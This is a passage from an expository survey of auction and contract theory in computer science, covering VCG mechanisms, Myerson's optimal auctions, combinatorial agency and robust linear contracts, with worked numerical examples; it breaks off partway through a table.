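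One solution is to restrict the allocations to a short list before seeing any bids, then find the best one on that list exactly. Theorists call such an algorithm maximal in range. VCG payments work again, because the earlier argument applies within the list. The shortest useful list contains only the allocations that give everything to one bidder. In the example, the best allocation on this list gives both slots to A, for a welfare of 10 instead of 13. With k bidders, the approximation ratio is at most k, because the best possible allocation is worth at most the sum of k bidders' values, and none of these exceeds the winner's value for everything.

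A ratio of k is poor when k is large, and researchers were slow to improve on it. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) described maximal-in-range algorithms with VCG payments as the only known general technique for building truthful mechanisms when bidders have more than one number to report. It identified the sale of identical units as the only kind of combinatorial auction with a known improvement on the dependence on k. In the same year, *VC v. VCG* (2009) reported "huge gaps" between the ratios of truthful algorithms and those of algorithms that could assume honest bids. It also gave the first lower bounds based on computational complexity for VCG-based combinatorial auctions.

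A theorem by Kevin Roberts explains why theorists found it so hard to find truthful alternatives to VCG. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, each can be chosen, and participants may assign any values to them. Truth-telling is then a dominant strategy only under rules that maximize a weighted sum of the values plus a constant for each outcome, a modest generalization of VCG. Novikov notes that the theorem is central to algorithmic mechanism design but rarely mentioned in the mainstream field. It does not strictly apply to auctions, because a bidder normally cares only about its own bundle, and theorists spent years working out how far this lets auctions depart from VCG.

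### Maximizing revenue, and settling for less

A seller who cares about revenue has a different problem, and Myerson solved it for a single item. Suppose the magazine has only the front cover to sell. It believes that firm D's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that firm E's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Myerson replaces each value v by a virtual value

ψ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

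where F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is below v, and f is the density. For D this gives 2v − 10, and for E it gives 2v − 20. The virtual value is a marginal revenue. If the magazine offered the slot to D alone at price p, it would sell with probability q = (10 − p)/10 and earn 10q(1 − q) on average. The derivative of that with respect to q is 10 − 20q, or 2p − 10.

Myerson proved that the expected revenue of any truthful auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. The revenue-maximizing auction therefore gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and the seller keeps the item if all virtual values are negative. This assumes that virtual values rise with values; otherwise the solution needs an extra step. The bidder with the higher value can lose. If D values the cover at 9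 and E at 13, their virtual values are 8 and 6, so D wins and pays 8, the lowest value at which it would still have won. The magazine handicaps the stronger bidder to make it pay more when it wins. On average this auction earns about 6.46.

A simpler auction sets a reserve price for each firm, 5 for D and 10 for E, the values at which their virtual values reach zero. Among the firms that meet their reserves, the one with the highest value wins and pays the larger of its own reserve and the next highest remaining value. With probability 1/2, firm E meets its reserve and pays 10. With probability 1/4, only D meets its reserve, and it pays 5. The average revenue is 6.25, within 4% of the optimum.

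The simple auction also earns at least half of the optimal revenue for any number of bidders with independent values, again assuming that virtual values rise with values. The proof splits the optimal revenue according to whether the simple and optimal auctions choose the same winner.

- When the winners coincide, so do their virtual values. These cases contribute at most the expected virtual value of the simple auction's winner, which is the simple auction's revenue.
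- When the winners differ, the simple auction's winner has outbid the optimal auction's winner and pays at least that bidder's value, which is never less than the virtual value. These cases also contribute at most the simple auction's revenue.

The revenue from the cases adds up to at most twice that of the simple auction. The seller still has to know enough to set the reserves, but she no longer has to compare virtual values across bidders. In their slides, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen trace the literature on "simple vs. optimal mechanisms" to a 2009 paper by Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden, and identify that literature as the model for asking the same question about contracts.

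### The two problems side by side

| | Combinatorial auction | Textbook contract |
|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | What each bundle is worth to each bidder | Which action the agent takes |
| What payments depend on | The bids | The outcome |
| Maximizing welfare | NP-hard in general | A comparison of n numbers |
| Where the computational difficulty lies | Choosing the allocation, and keeping bidders honest when the choice is only approximate | Nowhere, as long as the input lists every action and outcome |

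Lying takes a bidder no effort, so an auction's payments have to remove any gain from it. Under a contract, the agent reports nothing, and the danger is that he avoids effort. Feldman calls this challenge orthogonal to the one in mechanism design. Contract payments also depend on what happens after the agent acts, while VCG payments depend only on the bids and, in an ad auction, would be the same even if nobody saw the ads.

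The third row matters most for a computer scientist. In a contract problem, the action with the highest welfare is easy to find and just as easy to induce, because the agent will choose it if he keeps the whole reward. VCG works in much the same way, since it leaves each bidder with the total welfare minus a charge that the bidder cannot influence. The matching charge in a contract problem is the price the agent would pay to buy the project, which limited liability rules out. The principal therefore has to trade off total welfare against her share of it.

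So the obstacle appears in a combinatorial auction even when the seller wants only efficiency and all bidders are honest, whereas in a textbook contract it appears only when the principal maximizes their own utility, and solving n small linear programs overcomes it. Larger contract problems raise different difficulties. The principal's utility is a reward minus a payment, and Dütting and colleagues remark that such differences are generally hard to approximate. If a project earns 10 and the agent must get 9, a principal who overpays by 10% keeps 0.1 instead of 1.

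### Three explanations

In the outline of their 2019 tutorial, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen attribute the neglect of contracts to the youth of algorithmic game theory, the wider field that Nisan and Ronen helped to found. They argue that the field had existed for only two decades, so "naturally" it had not yet reached every rich area of economics. This is surely part of the explanation, since a small community cannot study everything at once. But it does not explain why auctions came before contracts. Economists' work on contracts was as old and as well known as their work on auctions, and computer scientists had already studied persuasion.

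The 2019 outline lists crowdsourcing platforms, freelance hiring, insurance and supply chains among the applications of contract theory that were moving online. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues attribute the recent "spike of interest" to this move, growing scale and richer data. Their 2026 introduction adds that online markets for services have recently grown as markets for goods did in the first two decades of the internet.

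These passages explain why interest rose, not why it had been low, though the second is easy to infer from the first. If goods went online first, auctions were the first incentive problem that computers had to solve thousands of times a day. The timing fits reasonably well, since a paper on adaptive contracts for crowdsourcing markets appeared at a conference in 2014, well after such platforms had become common, and most of the other work came later. The explanation is weaker for several founding problems of algorithmic mechanism design, such as paying for routes through a network, which theorists took up before a market existed because they were good problems.

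That suggests a third explanation, that contracts did not look like a good problem to complexity theorists. Linear programs solve the textbook model, which leaves little to prove about it. In their 2019 slides, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen describe the case of one agent and a fully listed input as "not interesting computationally", and in the 2021 paper, Dütting and colleagues call the polynomial-time solution "straightforward". Neither source presents this as the reason for the neglect, so the causal claim is again an inference.

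This is plausible, but linear programs also solve the textbook versions of the other two incentive problems. Dütting and colleagues note that for many basic problems in mechanism design, a single linear program finds the optimal randomized mechanism, and its size is polynomial in the number of combinations of the bidders' types. For persuasion, the size is polynomial in the number of states of the world and of actions open to the receiver. The programs differ in how soon they become too large. An auction normally has several bidders, and ten bidders with ten possible values each already produce ten billion combinations of types. The standard contract problem has only one agent, and its program stays small unless the outcomes or actions have an internal structure.

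The tutorial shows that the number of outcomes can grow exponentially even in a simple setting. In its example, a website owner pays a marketing agent to attract visitors, and the outcome is the set of visitor types that turn up. Two types give four possible outcomes, but thirty give more than a billion, and the linear programs need a variable for each outcome. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen list this among their criticisms of the linear-programming approach.

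Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan published a hard contract problem with many agents in 2006, under the name of combinatorial agency, but few others followed them. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen call the paper "way ahead of its time". If a shortage of hard problems had been the only obstacle, that paper should have removed it. The explanations probably work together. The linear programs gave theorists little reason to return to contracts, and the growth of online labour later gave them one.

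The success with auctions also helped. In their outline, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen say a second reason for the new interest is that classical contract theory had the same two faults as classical auction theory. It ignored computation, and it aimed at optimal designs that could be very complicated. By 2019 computer scientists had spent 15 to 20 years dealing with these faults in auctions and had methods they could apply to contracts. Researchers starting on contracts in 1999 would have had to invent these methods, including specific ones such as demand queries and the complement-free classes.

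### Was there really a neglect?

The claim in *The Complexity of Contracts* is about theoretical computer scientists. Other people had been designing contracts for computers and organizations well before 2019.

Three years before Nisan and Ronen's paper, Kraus (1996), in *An overview of incentive contracting*, studied how one automated agent can get another to do a task for it when the two have different owners and different goals, using robots and software agents as examples. The agent doing the work chooses how much effort to put in, and the one delegating it wants good work without close monitoring. Kraus identifies this as hidden action, citing two decades of work by economists. At the time, the best-known method for distributing tasks among programs was the contract net protocol, in which a manager announces a task and potential contractors bid for it. The protocol assumes that everyone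 shares a goal, so contractors need no incentive to bid truthfully or work hard. Kraus removed that assumption and adapted economists' contracts to a range of cases, including uncertainty about the world, repeated encounters, teams of contractors and competition for the job.

So some computer scientists had studied hidden action before 2006. But Kraus worked in distributed artificial intelligence and mainly asked which of the economists' solutions suits which situation. The later theory is about how the work of finding a contract grows with the size of the problem and how much a simpler contract loses. Researchers had already asked these questions about auctions, but not about contracts.

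The other case is the theory of active systems, which grew out of work Vladimir Burkov began in 1969 at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. It studies how a governing body should plan and reward the work of subordinates who have their own aims. Novikov, who leads the school's later work, compares its results with Western ones and finds that the two sides hardly cited each other for decades. His judgements about who was first deserve some caution, because he belongs to the school and says he made active use of large language models to collect and organize his material.

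The school's basic incentive problem is easier than the one in this field, because the principal can see the action. She names the action she wants, pays its cost if the agent takes it, and pays nothing otherwise. In the running example, she would offer 2 for action 3 and keep the entire welfare of 4, rather than the 3.5 she gets when the action is hidden. The Russian researchers later studied hidden action too. In 1993 they compared their models with Western contract theory, and a 1998 book by Novikov classifies thirteen kinds of incentive problem by what is uncertain and who knows it. The book proves that some single-step contract, which pays a fixed sum once the result reaches a threshold, is optimal if the principal and agent are risk-neutral, penalties are limited, and a strict form of the monotone likelihood ratio property holds.

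Very little of this concerns computation. By Novikov's own account, the school typically produces optimal mechanisms within given families and a catalogue of standard solutions, while Western researchers produce bounds on complexity and approximation. But the school's textbooks do contain worst-case efficiency bounds for tournaments, which Novikov compares to approximation results. Goubko also studied agents who can collude, and found the necessary extra payments with a linear program whose number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents. Obstacles of this kind later attracted computer scientists to contracts.

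The early work closest to the algorithmic approach may be a 1978 Western paper that Novikov mentions in passing. In it, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro considered a principal who does not know a parameter of the agent's costs. They looked for the contract that guarantees her the largest fraction of her full-information payoff, whatever the parameter's value. In their setting, that contract splits the output equally. This worst-case guarantee for a linear contract came decades before the more general ones of 2015 and 2019, although the benchmark and the source of uncertainty are different.

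## The first computational study of contracts, 2005–2012

When several people work on a project and only the joint result is visible, each can shirk and still collect part of the reward for the others' work. Economists call this free-riding. Bengt Holmström analysed it in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for partners who divide everything they produce among themselves.

Suppose two partners each choose an effort e, which costs e²/2 and adds e to their joint output. Welfare is highest when both choose an effort of 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the output equally, each bears the full cost of his effort but keeps only half of what it adds, so each chooses 1/2 and welfare falls from 1 to 3/4. Other splits don't lead both partners to choose the efficient effort either, because a partner does so only if he keeps all of the last unit he adds, and both cannot do that when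 their shares add up to one. Holmström proved that under any rule for dividing exactly the whole output, efficient effort is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone.

An outsider can solve the problem by collecting the output, paying each partner an amount equal to all of it, and charging each a fixed fee of 1. Both partners then choose an effort of 1, and the outsider breaks even. But if the total output were less than 1, the partners would owe her money, which limited liability forbids. A principal who cannot charge fees has to decide how many people's effort is worth paying for, and computer scientists took up this version of the problem.

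### Routing a packet

The computational study of contracts began with computer networks. Nisan and Ronen had found payments that make the owners of network links report their costs honestly, but assumed that the owners would then forward the traffic. Feldman, Chuang and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (2005). In their model, a packet passes through several nodes, and each hop loses it with probability k even if every node cooperates. A node that receives the packet can forward it at a cost c or drop it, and the sender sees only whether the packet reaches its destination.

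In an example with two nodes, k = 1/2 and c = 1.5, the sender promises the first node 6 and the second node 3 if the packet arrives. When the first node holds the packet, forwarding it gives a 1/4 chance of arrival, so the node's expected payment is 1.5. For the second node the chance is 1/2, so its expected payment is also 1.5. Both are just willing to forward, because this equals their cost c. Over all three hops, the packet arrives with probability 1/8, so the sender pays 9/8 on average. The nodes' average total cost is also 9/8, because the packet reaches the first node with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/4.

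A node that drops the packet is certain to earn nothing, so it cannot free-ride. Feldman and colleagues showed that monitoring every hop would therefore not lower the sender's average payment, although it would make forwarding each node's best choice whatever the others do. They also studied the case where the nodes' costs are hidden as well as their actions. If the sender divides each node's truth-inducing payment by the probability that a packet forwarded by that node will arrive, there is an equilibrium in which nodes report their costs honestly and forward the packet.

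The result changes in a second version of the model, where nodes choose between high-quality and low-quality forwarding. Low-quality forwarding takes less effort, and the packet sometimes arrives anyway. The best contract then fines the nodes for lost packets. If the sender cannot impose fines, she has to pay each node, on average, more than its cost.

### Hiring a team

Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial Agency*, turned this into a general theory of teams. The economist Eyal Winter joined them for the journal version (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012). Each agent i either works, at a cost cᵢ, or shirks at no cost. Success is worth v to the principal, and the project succeeds with probability f(S) if the agents in S work. Each additional agent who works raises this probability, which is positive even if nobody works.

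The principal pays only for success. If she wants the agents in S to work, the smallest payment that persuades agent i is

pᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S∖{i})],

his cost divided by the probability that his work adds. This leaves him an average gain of pᵢ·f(S∖{i}), exactly what he could collect by shirking while the others work. The principal's utility is f(S)(v − Σpᵢ), summed over the agents in S, and her problem is to choose S.

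In the main examples, each agent has his own task, which succeeds with probability δ if he works and with a lower probability γ if he shirks. An AND project succeeds only if every task does, and an OR project succeeds if at least one does. In a network project, each agent controls one link, and the project succeeds if successful links connect a source to a destination. Links in series act as an AND and parallel links as an OR.

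Babaioff and colleagues work out both projects for two agents with γ = 1/4, δ = 3/4 and a cost of 1.

| | AND project | OR project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with 0, 1 or 2 working | 1/16, 3/16, 9/16 | 7/16, 13/16, 15/16 |
| Payment for success if she hires one | 8 | 8/3 |
| Payment to each if she hires both | 8/3 | 8 |
| Principal's utility, hiring none | v/16 | 7v/16 |
| Principal's utility, hiring one | 3v/16 − 3/2 | 13v/16 − 13/6 |
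| Principal's utility, hiring both | 9v/16 − 3 | 15v/16 − 15 |
| Whom she hires | Nobody up to v = 6, then both | Nobody up to v ≈ 5.8, one up to v ≈ 102.7, then both |
| Whom she would hire if she saw effort | Nobody up to v = 4, then both | Nobody up to v ≈ 2.7, one up to v = 8, then both |

In the AND project, each agent's work makes the other's more useful. A lone worker adds only 1/8 to the chance of success and needs a payment of 8, but when both work, each adds 3/8 and needs only 8/3. Hiring exactly one agent is never optimal.

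In the OR project, a second worker raises the chance of success by only 1/8, so he needs a payment of 8. He also makes the first worker less important, and that agent's payment has to triple from 8/3 to 8. The average wage bill rises from about 2.2 to 15. The second agent's effort would increase welfare whenever v exceeds 8, but the principal does not pay for it until v passes 102.7. (The 2006 version has 42.7 here because it counts only one of the two payments.)

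These payments do not guarantee that the agents work. In the AND project, an agent who expects the other to shirk raises the probability of success by only 1/8 if he works. At a payment of 8/3, that increase is worth 1/3 to him, less than his cost of 1, so it is also an equilibrium for both agents to shirk. Babaioff and colleagues assume that the principal can suggest the equilibrium she prefers. Here the agents would have reason to follow her suggestion, since each gains 1/2 on average if both work and 1/6 if neither does. Winter had earlier required payments under which everyone working is the only equilibrium.

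### How the team grows

As the project's value v rises, the probability of success and the average wage bill under the optimal contract never fall. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, for any number of identical agents, the principal of an AND project switches from hiring nobody to hiring everybody at a single value of v, while the principal of an OR project adds agents one at a time.

Complementarity alone does not guarantee a single jump when effort is hidden. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 with zero, one or two agents working, again at a cost of 1 each. The second agent adds more than the first, so a principal who saw effort would go directly from hiring neither to hiring both as the value of success rose. With hidden effort, she hires exactly one when success is worth between about 4.44 and 4.53 to her. Babaioff and colleagues show that a single jump occurs exactly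 when, for every smaller team, the wage bill as a fraction of the full team's exceeds the team's contribution to the chance of success as a fraction of the full team's contribution.

When agents differ, the principal may even leave out the best one. In another of their examples, agent 1 working alone succeeds with probability 0.95, while agents 2 and 3 each succeed alone with probability 0.01 but together with probability 0.99. Agents 1 and 3 together would succeed with a slightly higher probability, 0.9901, but with v = 200 the principal hires 2 and 3. Agent 3 raises the probability of success by 0.98 when he joins agent 2 and needs a payment of about 1, but he would raise it by only 0.04 if he joined agent 1 and would need about 25. If the principal could see effort, she would never choose a less productive agent over a more productive one with the same cost.

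### The loss from unseen effort

Babaioff and colleagues measure how much the principal loses from hidden action by dividing her utility when she can see effort by her utility when she cannot. They call the largest value of this ratio over all v the price of unobservability. In the two-agent AND project it is 11/3, reached at v = 6, where her utility is 11/8 if effort is visible and 3/8 if it is hidden. In the OR project it is 19/13, or about 1.46.

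For an AND project with n identical agents, the ratio is

(δ/γ)ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 − γ/δ,

which has no upper limit. With γ = 1/4 and δ = 3/4, ten agents already bring it to nearly 20,000. If agents have diminishing returns, meaning that f is submodular, the ratio is at most 2n, and some projects of this kind reach n/2. Babaioff and colleagues conclude that monitoring is likely to be most valuable where agents complement one another.

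However, the ratio can exaggerate the loss. It grows without limit as γ approaches zero, even though in the routing model, hidden action causes no loss when a shirking agent is certain to fail. With two agents, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the ratio is about 100, but the principal loses only about 0.02 on a project worth about 2. The ratio is large because she earns almost nothing when she hires nobody. In the ten-agent example, the loss is about 5, half the total cost of everyone's effort.

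### Finding the best team

Given a full table of f, a computer can find the best team by checking every set, in time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table has 2ⁿ entries, so Babaioff and colleagues also considered algorithms that can only make value queries in their 2006 paper. Such an algorithm may need exponentially many queries.

In their proof, Babaioff and colleagues hide one good team among all the sets of n/2 agents. The good team and all larger sets are almost certain to succeed, while every other set has almost no chance. Each member of the good team is therefore indispensable, and the principal pays each one about c. The project's value v is c/2 above the team's total wage, so the principal makes a small profit with this team and a loss with any other. Querying other sets does not reveal the good team, so the algorithm may have to try nearly all sets of n/2 agents.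 With 50 agents, there are about 126 trillion such sets. This bound holds whether or not P = NP.

A network describes f much more compactly, but Babaioff and colleagues proved that the problem is still #P-hard for networks in which each agent controls one link. Problems in #P involve counting solutions, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as anything in NP. The proof uses network reliability, the problem of computing the probability that randomly failing links still connect two points, which was already known to be #P-hard. It adds one more agent in series with the network and makes his work so ineffective that the principal hires him last. The reliability of the original network can be computed from the value of v at which she hires him, so an algorithm for optimal contracts would also compute reliability. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from evaluating f, which is hard even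 without an incentive problem.

The best team is easier to find in some networks. For an AND project whose agents have equal costs but different probabilities, the principal can rank the agents by δᵢ/γᵢ. The best team always consists of the top k agents in this ranking, for some k from 0 to n, so the principal has to compare only n + 1 teams. There is also a polynomial-time algorithm for an AND of several OR groups when the agents within each group are identical.

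In *Computing Optimal Contracts in Series-Parallel Heterogeneous Combinatorial Agencies* (2009), Yuval Emek and Michal Feldman showed that an OR project with differing agents can have exponentially many optimal teams as v varies. An algorithm that lists them all therefore takes exponential time in the worst case. The journal version is *Computing optimal contracts in combinatorial agencies* (Emek and Feldman, 2012). Their result refuted a conjecture by Babaioff and colleagues, who had shown in 2006 that when two networks are joined in series, the number of teams that are optimal for some v is less than the sum of the numbers for the two parts. They conjectured the same for networks in parallel, which would leave at most n + 1 optimal teams in any OR project.

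### Random effort and unwanted help

Two follow-up papers found that hidden action can make it profitable for the principal to ask for less effort. In *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2014), agents may choose at random whether to work. Consider an OR project with two agents, γ = 0.09, δ = 0.91, a cost of 1 and v = 348. If both always work, each needs a payment of about 13.6 and the principal earns 318.3. If each works with probability 0.92, the other's effort matters more often, so the payment falls to about 7.8 and the principal earns 324.3.

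That is a gain of 1.8%, and the largest that Babaioff and colleagues found in simulations was 2.3%. The upper bounds they proved are much looser. The principal can at most double her utility with two agents, and can multiply it by at most n with n agents if the agents are identical or the project has diminishing returns. For supermodular projects, including every AND project, she gains nothing. The arrangement is fragile because an agent randomizes only if he is exactly indifferent, and even a slight raise makes him work all the time.

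The other paper, *Free-Riding and Free-Labor in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan), showed that a principal can gain by asking agents to do less even when their extra effort is free. For example, suppose an OR project is worth 5, and a volunteer completes his task with probability 0.2 if he works, at no cost, and always fails if he stays idle. A paid agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works, at a cost of 1, and 0.1 if he shirks. If the volunteer works, the project succeeds with probability 0.92, but the principal must promise the paid agent 1.56 for success to make him work, so her expected profit is 3.16. If the volunteer stays idle, the probability falls to 0.9, but she only has to promise 1.25, and her expected profit rises to 3.38.

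### Why few followed

Slides hosted by SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, list papers on contracts with multiple agents from 2005, 2006 and 2009, then none until 2023. Michal Feldman is an author of all four papers, and the list may be selective. In the 2025 survey, Feldman credits the two versions of *Combinatorial Agency* with pioneering the field and names papers from 2016 and 2019 as the next influential ones. Both cover contracts with individual agents rather than teams.

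Neither source explains the gap, so there is little evidence about its causes. The first results may have discouraged researchers by ruling out efficient algorithms both for general projects and for networks. The 2012 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, may also have given computer scientists little reason to return to the problem, because it focused on team size and the loss from unseen effort and left out the hardness results. A shortage of questions is a less likely cause, since the 2006 paper lists five open ones and suggests further research on approximation algorithms.

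## Simple contracts against optimal ones, 2015–2019

While research on teams paused, researchers studying a single agent returned to a question Holmström and Milgrom had raised in 1987: why are so many contracts linear, paying the agent a fixed share of the reward? Holmström and Milgrom suspected that the reason was robustness, and that no traditional Bayesian model could show this, because such models have the principal assign probabilities to whatever she does not know. Two later papers dropped those probabilities and evaluated each contract by its worst case. The second also measured how much a principal can lose by using a linear contract when she knows enough to compute the optimal one.

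### When the principal knows only some of the actions

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considered a principal who knows only some of the agent's actions. The agent may have any other actions, with any costs and any probabilities over the possible rewards. The principal judges a contract by its guarantee, which is her lowest expected utility over all sets of actions that contain the ones she knows. Carroll proved that some linear contract maximizes this guarantee. The theorem assumes risk neutrality, limited liability, a lowest reward of zero and at least one known action with positive welfare.

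Suppose a contract pays the agent a third of the reward, and some known action would give him a utility of 400. He takes an unknown action only if it gives him at least 400, so his expected payment is at least 400. The principal keeps two units for every unit she pays, so her expected profit is at least 800.

If the agent's best known action gives him utility U under a share α, the principal is guaranteed at least U(1 − α)/α. A known action with expected reward R and cost c gives U = αR − c, so the guarantee is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². The principal calculates this guarantee for each known action and chooses the share that gives the largest one.

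In the running example, the three actions have expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6 and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. If he may have other actions too, the principal can guarantee herself (2 − 1)² = 1 using action 2 and (√6 − √2)², or about 1.07, using action 3. She therefore offers him √(2/6), or about 58%, of the reward, which gives him 1.46 if he takes action 3. Her worst case is that he also has a free action with an expected reward just above 2.54. His share of that reward would be slightly more than 1.46, so he would choose the free action, and she would keep only about 1.07.

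The contract (0, 0, 3) is optimal if the agent has only these three actions, but it guarantees the principal less. It gives him an expected payoff of 0.5, so he would switch to a free action that produced the reward of 7 with probability slightly above 1/6 and nothing otherwise. She would then be left with about (7 − 3)/6, or 0.67.

Carroll's proof turns any such contract into a linear one that is at least as good. If we plot each reward on the horizontal axis and its payment on the vertical axis, the contract (0, 0, 3) gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). An action's expected reward and expected payment are weighted averages of these coordinates, so every possible action lies in the triangle with these points as corners. The agent accepts only actions with an expected payment of at least 0.5, and the worst of these for the principal lies on the triangle's upper edge, the line from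 (0, 0) to (7, 3).

If that line becomes the contract, the agent gets 3/7 of every reward. The new contract never pays less than the old one, so his known actions are worth at least as much to him as before. The principal keeps 4 for every 3 she pays, so raising his minimum also raises hers. His rises from 0.5 to 0.71, because action 2 now earns him something for the middle reward, and hers rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The general proof uses a line like this for any contract with a positive guarantee, except the contract that pays nothing, which is already linear. If the line starts above zero, it includes a fixed payment that doesn't affect what the agent does, so the principal also gains by dropping it.

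This worst case seems unrealistic, because people can rarely produce output at no cost. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still optimal if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected reward and that minimum is a convex function. The theorem also holds if the agent has at most one unknown action. But the argument fails if the unknown actions have to resemble the known ones, because the worst point on the edge may then be unattainable.

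Carroll's theorem compares only deterministic contracts. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that if the best linear contract has a positive share, the principal can strictly raise her guarantee by drawing the share at random. The example suggests that this works because the same set of actions cannot be the worst case for both a share of 1/2 and a share of 58%. For a share of 1/2, the worst case is a free action with an expected reward of 2, which leaves the principal 1. For a share of 58%, it is a free action with an expected reward of 2.54. An agent who had both actions would take the second under either share, so the principal would get 1.27 at a share of 1/2. The lottery is still over linear contracts, but it helps only a principal who believes that the actions available to the agent do not depend on the draw.

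Carroll also warns that the theorem does not justify assuming that the principal knows every action and then restricting her to linear contracts, as economists often do to keep the mathematics manageable. This is because the share with the best guarantee is generally not the best share for a known set of actions. With only the three actions of the example, shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both earn her 3. In Carroll's setting, a share of 1/2 guarantees her 1, but a share of 1/4 guarantees her nothing, because it leaves the agent a utility of zero and he would switch to any costless action that gave him even a slight gain.

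### When the principal knows only the averages

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) proved a theorem in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that supports that practice. Their principal knows every action, its cost and its expected reward. She also knows the possible rewards, the lowest of which is zero, but not their probabilities. The best linear contract then gives her the highest worst-case utility of any contract with limited liability, where the worst case is over all probabilities that match the known expected rewards.

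A linear contract pays αRᵢ on average for action i whatever the probabilities, so the principal's utility does not depend on what she doesn't know. For any other contract, the proof draws a straight line from its payment for a reward of zero to its payment for the highest reward, and treats the line as a contract. Let i* be the action that the line induces. The proof then chooses probabilities under which the original contract also induces i* and costs the principal at least as much as the line does.

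If an action produces only the lowest and highest rewards, its expected payment under the original contract lies on the line. If the contract is not a straight line, its payment for some intermediate reward lies off the line.

- If that payment is above the line, let i* produce the intermediate reward and let all other actions produce only the extremes. The original contract then pays at least as much as the line for i* and the same for everything else.
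- If it is below the line, let i* produce only the extremes and let the others produce the intermediate reward. The original contract then pays the same for i* and no more for anything else.

In both cases the agent still chooses i*, and the principal does no better than with the line. Removing any fixed payment from the line leaves a linear contract. If the line slopes downward, paying nothing is at least as good for the principal.

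For the contract (0, 0, 3), the line is again a share of 3/7. That share induces action 2, which gives the agent 0.71, while action 3 gives him 0.57. The middle payment of 0 is below the line, so suppose action 2 instead produces the reward of 7 with probability 4/7 and nothing otherwise, which keeps its average at 4, while action 3 is unchanged. Under (0, 0, 3), the agent now takes action 2, because it gives him 0.71 and action 3 still gives him 0.5. The principal's utility falls from 3.5 to 2.29. With a share of 1/2, it would be 3 both before and after the change.

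This result is only as convincing as the assumption that a principal knows averages exactly and nothing else. A firm may have a better idea of a salesperson's average sales than of the whole distribution. But it may also believe that better results are stronger evidence of effort, and the probabilities in the proof can violate this belief. In the example, a reward of 1 can now come only from action 3, while the best reward is only 1.46 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2. The theorem does not cover a principal who can rule out such cases.

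### The upper envelope

A principal who knows everything can compute the optimal contract, but may still prefer a commission because it is easier to explain. Dütting and colleagues asked how much profit she can lose by using a commission instead. Their main tool is a graph of the agent's utility from each action. Under a share α, action i gives him αRᵢ − cᵢ, a straight line in α with slope Rᵢ. He picks the action whose line is highest, so his utility follows the upper envelope of the lines, a chain of segments that bends upward. In the running example, the lines are 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2.

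| Share α | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Agent's choice | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Action 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Action 2 | 3 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Action 2 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Action 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Action 3 | 0 |

The agent changes his action where two segments meet, at the critical values 1/4 and 1/2. In general, the critical value between two neighbouring actions on the envelope is the extra cost divided by the extra expected reward, (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁). Between critical values, a higher share only moves money from the principal to the agent, so her utility (1 − α)Rᵢ falls until the next switch. She therefore only needs to check α = 0 and the critical values. Here the two critical values give her ¾ · 4 = 3 and ½ · 6 = 3, so the best linear contract earns her 3, compared with 3.5 for the optimal contract.

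Since the envelope bends upward, the slopes increase from left to right, and each new action has a higher expected reward and a higher cost than the one before. At α = 1 the height of each line is the action's welfare, so the last action on the envelope has the highest welfare of any action. Some actions never appear on the envelope. For example, if three actions have expected rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and costs of 0, 1 and 2, the agent would need a share of 1/2 to choose the second over the first, but from a share of 2/5 he already prefers the third.

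### Why the ratio is at most n

Number the actions on the envelope from 1 to N, write Wᵢ for the welfare Rᵢ − cᵢ, and let αᵢ be the smallest share that induces action i, so that α₁ = 0. At αᵢ the agent is indifferent between actions i − 1 and i. Switching to i raises welfare by Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁ and gives him nothing, so the whole increase goes to the principal. Her utility after the switch, (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ, is therefore at least Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁. Action 1 is free, so it gives her exactly W₁. Adding these up,

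W_N = W₁ + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_N − W_{N−1}) ≤ Σᵢ (1 − αᵢ)Rᵢ.

Every term on the right is the principal's utility under some linear contract, so the sum is at most N times her utility under the best linear contract. The left side is the highest achievable welfare, and no contract can give her more than that because the agent's expected payment must cover his cost. The approximation ratio is therefore at most N, which is at most n.

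If the free action earns nothing, its term is zero and the bound improves to n − 1. In the running example, the bound is then 2, while the actual ratio is 3.5/3, or about 1.17.

### An instance in which every share earns 1

Dütting and colleagues also showed that no better bound in terms of n is possible. Their instance has expected rewards Rᵢ = 1/εⁱ⁻¹ and costs cᵢ = Rᵢ − i + ε(i − 1) for small ε. Here is the instance with three actions and ε = 0.1.

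| | Expected reward | Cost | Welfare | Critical share | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 8.1/9 = 0.9 | 0.1 · 10 = 1 |
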